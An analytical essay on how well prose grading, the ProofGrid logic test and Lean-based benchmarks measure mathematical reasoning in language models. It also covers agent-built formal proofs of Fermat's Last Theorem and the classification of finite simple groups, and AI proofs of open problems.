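The prose scores depend on graders, who make mistakes. In the *Open Proof Corpus*, 13 judges with experience of olympiad mathematics graded 5,062 proofs by language models. Two judges read about 10% of these proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

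(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%. The true rate may be higher, because two judges can overlook the same subtle error. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs in a test set of 292.

Grading errors can move a score in either direction. Suppose that a share t of the proofs is correct, and that the grader rejects a share r of the correct proofs and accepts a share a of the wrong ones. The measured score is then:

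t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

If a grader rejects 5% of correct proofs and accepts 5% of wrong ones (r = a = 5%), a true score of 80% becomes 77% and one of 10% becomes 14%. Such a grader makes the gap between prose and Lean look too narrow for a strong model and too wide for a weak one. A grader that errs only by accepting wrong proofs always makes the gap look too wide. If GPT-5.5 had erred only in this way and accepted 30% of GLM-5.1's wrong proofs on Level II, the true score would be about 64% instead of 75%. Grading errors would explain the whole gap only if GPT-5.5 had accepted 75% of the wrong proofs, which is hard to believe of a strong model.

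The FATE graders were generous in counting supporting arguments from anywhere in a model's output, which could run to many pages, along with the proof it presented as final. But at least one of their verdicts looks too strict. The problem was to show that the ring k[X, Y, Z]/(X² − Y², Y² − Z², XY, YZ, ZX) is Gorenstein, a condition from commutative algebra. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it is enough to show that the elements sent to zero by X, Y and Z form a one-dimensional space. Jiang and colleagues call this a factual error and report that every attempt they tested made it. But this is a standard theorem for Artinian local rings, such as this one, and the elements here are the multiples of X². The graders seem to have rejected a correct step, which would make the prose scores slightly too low.

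Other errors are easy to miss in prose. In a proof that no group with 396 elements is simple, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 assumed that there were 99 subgroups of order 4 and counted 99 × 3 = 297 non-identity elements in them. The count is right only if no two of the subgroups share one of these elements, which the model never proved. A hurried grader might accept the count, but Lean would reject it without a proof that the subgroups share only the identity.

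Models rarely point out such gaps themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect proofs and found only 114 in which the model admitted it could not solve the problem.

### ProofGrid, a test with a smaller language

Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a prompt cannot teach a model Lean. They designed ProofGrid to check proofs mechanically, as Lean does, but to require much less prior knowledge. In its 15 tasks, models write proofs, check them, or restore missing parts. Most tasks use NDL, a small proof language whose rules fit in a short prompt, and the rest use plain equations.

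The problems have no mathematical content. A very easy one might give the premises "p implies q", "q implies r" and "not r", and ask for a proof of "not p". The model can assume p and derive q and then r, which contradicts "not r", and so conclude "not p". The letters stand for nothing in particular, so the model can't use a theorem it remembers about them.

The checker overlooks minor slips of notation and reports the first real error. A misspelled rule name could count as a slip, but deriving p from "p implies q" and q is an error in logic. The checker therefore tests logic separately from notation, whereas Lean rejects a proof for an error in either. With this checker, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that leading models often had a sound plan for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out.

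One study tested 24 models released since late 2024. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. The same three models were within four points of each other on MATH 500, which checks only final answers. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. The leading models now do well on several basic tasks, but no model solves the most difficult ones.

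Models also often made an invalid inference in a proof, then correctly rejected it when given it alone. Such a model can recognize the error but doesn't reliably avoid it in a long argument, which a score for finished proofs would not reveal.

ProofGrid's main limitation is how little its problems resemble mathematics. Propositional logic deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "implies". It cannot express "for every number n there is a larger prime", let alone prove it by induction. Equational logic handles only equations. Neither requires a model to find a useful definition, choose which of thousands of known theorems to apply, or find an example such as the values of x, y and z in the 1988 Putnam problem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou exclude stored knowledge to measure reasoning alone. But mathematicians reason with what they know, so a high score on ProofGrid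 would be weak evidence that a model can do algebra or analysis.

ProofGrid doesn't entirely remove prior exposure. Logic textbooks contain many proofs in similar systems, and a model trained on them has an advantage over one that learns the rules from the prompt. The designers of a forgiving checker also have to decide what counts as a slip, a judgment that a strict checker doesn't require. ProofGrid separates models more widely than MATH 500 does, but a wide spread alone doesn't show that the test measures reasoning.

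### What a pass and a failure show

If the formal statement is right and the check is sound, a pass in Lean shows that the system produced a correct proof. Concluding that the system reasoned also requires ruling out the other explanations covered earlier, mainly that it memorized the proof or that an automatic tactic found it. A failure shows only that the system did not produce an accepted proof within its budget.

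How well a Lean result shows whether a model had a correct argument depends on how reliably the model can translate correct arguments into Lean. Suppose a model has a correct argument for half of the theorems in a test, and automation or luck yields a proof for 5% of the rest. The table shows the probability that the model had a correct argument for a theorem, given the result.

| Correct arguments that become accepted proofs | After a pass | After a failure |
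|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 49% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% |

Before the Lean test, there was a 50% probability that the model's mathematics was correct. If the model translates badly into Lean, a pass raises that probability noticeably, but a failure hardly changes it. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1 failed FATE-H problems in Lean whether or not its prose was correct, so its failures were not evidence about its mathematics. If the model translates well, a failure is as informative as a pass.

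A pass is therefore usually stronger evidence than a failure. It is also more durable, because a proof that Lean has correctly accepted stays correct, while a problem that a model failed can later be solved with more attempts, a search tool or a new model. Anyone who concluded from the first PutnamBench results in 2024 that language models could not reason at Putnam competition level would have been wrong within two years.

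Failures in Lean are becoming more informative as models and harnesses improve. If a system that has solved all of PutnamBench cannot prove a new theorem of similar difficulty, the formal statement may be false, or the system may have no mathematical argument to formalize. Lack of fluency in Lean is no longer the most likely explanation.

### Skill with one system, or the best evidence of reasoning?

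Arkoudas and Batzoglou's criticism implies that a Lean score mainly measures skill with Lean. The FATE results support this, since the best of the four models in prose was the worst in Lean. Training for Lean did not seem to improve a model's mathematics. On FATE-H, the specialized prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 39% in prose, while DeepSeek-V3, a general model built on the same base, scored 40%.

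Long and colleagues defend formal tests by arguing that a correct final answer often doesn't show whether the model followed a valid argument. The *Open Proof Corpus* supports this. On problems with a final answer, o3's score fell by almost 30% when the judges also required a valid proof, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by only 8%.

Writing Lean can also improve a model's reasoning. While working on a FATE-X problem about a group with 1,785 elements, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a formula for the total number of elements but left out those whose order is not prime. It noticed and corrected the mistake only when it tried to state the formula in Lean. Stating exactly what a formula counts is part of mathematics, so the model's skill with Lean and its reasoning partly overlapped here.

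The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the criticism applies mainly to failures and the defense to successes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also want proofs that a machine can check, but they object to Lean because it requires so much prior knowledge. That objection is much weaker when a model has produced an accepted proof, since the model evidently had the knowledge it needed. The objection matters for low scores and comparisons between models. In those cases, a tester can have experts read the prose behind the failed proofs, as the FATE team did.

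## What large and new formal proofs show

Most competition problems are short and need little beyond what Mathlib contains, so even a perfect score on them doesn't show how well a system would handle research mathematics. Since 2025, researchers have built tests from working Lean projects and graduate courses. AI systems have also written some very long formal proofs, as well as formal proofs of results that nobody had proved before.

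### Tests from research projects and graduate courses

*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) uses 613 theorems from six Lean projects on research-level mathematics. Each project has a blueprint, a prose outline whose main theorems link to their Lean versions, and the test includes only these main theorems. The human-written proofs of these theorems average 16.6 lines, compared with 6.6 for the surrounding auxiliary lemmas.

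The best of the five small models tested, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved 8.8% of the theorems within 128 attempts, and 10.3% when the prompt included the human proof in prose. The same model proves about 76% of the miniF2F problems in 32 attempts. Adding the project's auxiliary lemmas to the prompt raised its success rate to 14.7% without the prose proof and 16.7% with it. The lemmas helped much more than the prose proofs, although some of those proofs are too terse to follow outside their project. Results varied widely between projects. The model proved 32.1% of the theorems in a project on the exponent-3 case of Fermat's Last Theorem, but no model proved more than three of the 110 in a project on Carleson's theorem in analysis.

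AutoformBench, by Arnal and colleagues, tests agents on similar work under much better conditions. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced textbooks and lecture courses. The agent receives the formal statement, the definitions it needs and the source's prose proof. Arnal and colleagues chose theorems that Mathlib doesn't directly cover, so the agent usually has to build missing lemmas and definitions first. It can search Mathlib and run Lean, but it has no internet access and can spend at most $200 per task. Some tasks have several gaps to fill, and the agent gets credit only if comparator, the Lean project's grading tool, accepts a proof for every gap.

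GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the tasks (82%) with one run per task. The other eight models together solved only one task that Astra missed, and no model solved the remaining 59. In Astra's accepted solutions, 94% of the proof code was in supporting lemmas and definitions rather than the requested proofs. Competition problems hardly test the ability to write this supporting material.

An experiment with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests that Astra's score also depends on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of the 230 single-gap tasks (70.9%) when it worked as an agent, but only six (2.6%) when it had to write its whole answer at once, without tools or error messages. On a set of 72 tasks, removing the tool for searching Mathlib made no clear difference, but removing both ways of running Lean cut the number solved from 43 or 44 to four. The models in RLMEval also wrote their proofs without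 feedback, so their low scores may reflect that setup as much as their mathematical ability.

FormalProofBench requires less groundwork, because Ravi and colleagues chose problems whose proofs need only what Mathlib contains. The problems come from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams. A model receives the problem in prose and in Lean, but no prose proof. It has 40 turns to search Mathlib and test code, and can submit only one proof. In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 33.5%.

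Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) is the leaderboard for a revised version of the test. By October 29, 2026, four systems had solved all 100 problems in the test's private half: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Logical Intelligence's AlephProver. Sonnet 5.5 solved them for $0.56 a problem. Old and new scores aren't strictly comparable because of the revision, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from a third of the problems to all of them.

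The rules differed somewhat between systems. AlephProver scored 99% in its first run. Logical Intelligence then asked for a larger budget, and AlephProver proved the last problem in a second run for $113. Every other system had one run. Harmonic's Aristotle, which scored 86%, searched the web on 60 of the problems, which Vals AI had no way to prevent. Low scores can also mislead. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting a proof, but nearly every proof it did submit was correct.

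The problems on lean-eval, the Lean project's leaderboard, are harder still. The project asks for theorems that can be stated with at most about a page of new definitions. Axiom's prover ranks first, with 264 problems solved. They include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl proved recently, and Milnor's discovery of "exotic" seven-dimensional spheres. Outside teams submit finished proofs, so the count doesn't show the prover's success rate, how many attempts each proof took, or how much people helped.

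| Test | What counts as solved | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RLMEval | At least one of 128 attempts is accepted | 10.3% (2025) |
| ProofBench | The single submitted proof is accepted | 100%, four systems (October 2026) |
| AutoformBench | Comparator accepts every proof in the task | 281 of 341 tasks (November 2026) |
| lean-eval | Comparator accepts a proof, however the team obtained it | 264 problems |

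### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

One of the six projects in RLMEval, led by Buzzard at Imperial College London, aims to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The work was expected to take years, but in August 2026 dozens of agents running on Anthropic's Claude produced a complete formal proof in 11 days.

The argument itself came from people. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ has a solution in positive whole numbers for some prime p of at least 5. (Smaller exponents need separate proofs.) The solution gives rise to a particular elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve.
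2. Barry Mazur's work shows that a certain structure attached to this curve, its mod p representation, contains no smaller structure of the same kind.
3. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved that curves of this type are modular, meaning that their arithmetic matches that of a modular form, a highly symmetric function.
4. By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, a modular form of a very restricted kind would then have to exist. No such form exists, so the equation has no solution.

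According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's later exposition of the proof. They built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one.

The agents had to supply nearly everything else that Lean requires. A published proof skips routine steps and cites decades of earlier work, most of which Mathlib doesn't contain. The agents wrote the missing definitions, decided which intermediate theorems to state, and proved 29,511 of them. They often proved a deep theorem only in the special case they needed.

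Some of this work required mathematical judgment. On the fifth day, an agent had to classify line bundles, a type of geometric object, on a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. When it got stuck using a geometric method, it found a way to use a theorem of John Milnor that turns the question into algebra. Agents also checked each other's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma, but another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about.

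These examples come from excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in them. They are evidence that the agents sometimes reasoned well, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Anthropic describes the mathematical input as occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

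But Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had also designed Prove2Me, the platform on which the agents worked. Several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me keeps a graph of all statements and their dependencies, so that an agent can see what remains to be proved. It also stores a prose description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results, and it keeps statements and proofs in separate files to speed up compilation. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, credits it with making the proof possible. The lab has a stake in that claim, but the earlier failures support it.

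The run took about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. Such a success shows what a capable model can do with a large budget and good organization, but not what it could do in a single attempt at a single theorem.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that the result shows what formalization can now do but shows nothing about mathematics. He is right that the theorem was already known, but his view is a little too harsh on the agents, because finding a workable route and spotting a false lemma are part of doing mathematics.

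Memory of the published mathematics clearly helped the agents. In one excerpt, an agent tries to recall how Wiles and later authors dealt with the prime 5, then reconstructs the argument from what it remembers. But no complete formal proof existed for them to recall. The run is therefore strong evidence that Claude can formalize known mathematics in Lean on a very large scale, and much weaker evidence that it could have found the proof on its own.

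### An error in the classification of finite simple groups

Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them as a few infinite families and 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

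Published work again supplied the overall argument. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents the blueprint given to the agents at the start, whose statements are drawn from 139 papers and books. The agents then had to write the definitions and proofs in Lean. The project credits 31 people, eight of them as mathematical contributors, so it probably involved more expert direction than the Fermat proof.

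Parts of the published proof were wrong, so the agents could not simply translate the articles. Most of the errors were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one.

The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The theorem classifies unbalanced finite groups, which *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines as follows. For a finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. An involution is an element t that is not the identity but whose square is, and C(t) is the set of elements that commute with t. The group G is unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t.

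A 1986 proof of the theorem relied on a false assertion. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) gives one counterexample, the group PSL₂(49). The theorem is true, but it needed a new proof. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a repair, which uses a new result based on a theory Solomon published in 1976.

This episode is better evidence of reasoning than the millions of lines that follow the published articles. A system that only translated the 1986 proof would have got stuck, since Lean does not accept a proof of a false assertion. Somebody had to recognize that the assertion was false and find another argument. But the credit is also hardest to divide here, because some of the leading experts on the classification took part in the repair.

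Other formalizations have needed less help. Scientific American reports that Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss only a research paper on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and that Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) distinguishes autoformalization, in which a model writes the Lean code with little human input, from semi-autoformalization, in which a person guides the definitions and statements. Gauss's proof and the Fermat proof are close to autoformalization. The classification, which had a blueprint and expert contributors, probably falls between the two.

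### Proofs of open problems

In each of these projects, the agents started from a human proof, which open problems don't have. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

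Buzzard writes on Xena that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Others can check a formal proof of the main theorem for roughly 250 of the 290 results with code.

OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with formal proofs preventing such errors, but it is only one case. More than half of all the papers had no Lean code, so a paper chosen at random would probably have lacked it too.

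The best-known new result is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Novaknown reports that six checkers accepted the proof's formal version. Anthropic describes earlier work in which Claude raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude also produced a formally verifiable proof of that result, and two mathematicians at Anthropic checked its paper.

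### What new proofs say about memorization

If a system solves an open problem in Lean, it can't have memorized the solution, provided that the formal statement matches the problem and the problem is truly open. A proof may have gone unnoticed in an old paper.

New proofs show only that a system can do more than reproduce complete proofs from its training data. It may still remember methods and earlier theorems. Claude's result on the zeta function, for example, drew on decades of research by mathematicians. Mathematicians also build on what they have read, so this is not a serious objection.

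The evidence applies only to the system that found the proof. It doesn't show that a smaller prover worked out its miniF2F proofs, since that prover may have much less ability and may have trained on the test. It also doesn't show how the same system solved an older problem. A model that can prove a new theorem may still have reproduced a published PutnamBench solution, because that takes less work.

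New proofs also don't provide a success rate unless the developer reports the failures. Suppose a company announces formal proofs of three open problems. Its system solved 30% of the problems if it tried ten, but only 0.1% if it tried 3,000. The proofs are equally correct in both cases, but the higher rate suggests a much better chance of solving the next problem.

OpenAI's release is unusual in that the approximate total number of problems is known. Progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems is a rate of roughly 9%. The rate for complete solutions must be lower, because the 372 include partial progress. The 9% also applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, and open problems vary widely in difficulty, from ones that have resisted experts for a century to ones that have had little attention.

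OpenAI's results are better evidence than the classification of what a system can do alone, because a single prompt leaves people little room to guide the mathematics. But a single prompt can start a long run with tools and many attempts, so the results don't separate the model's contribution from that of its harness. With other systems, people do more of the surrounding work. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals had accepted papers based on proofs by Axiom's prover. The system had translated the problems into Lean and proved them, but people had written the articles.

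A tester could measure how much the model contributes by giving the same open problems to the model alone and to the full system, as Arnal and colleagues did with textbook theorems. The tester would have to do this before anyone publishes a solution, since later models could learn it.
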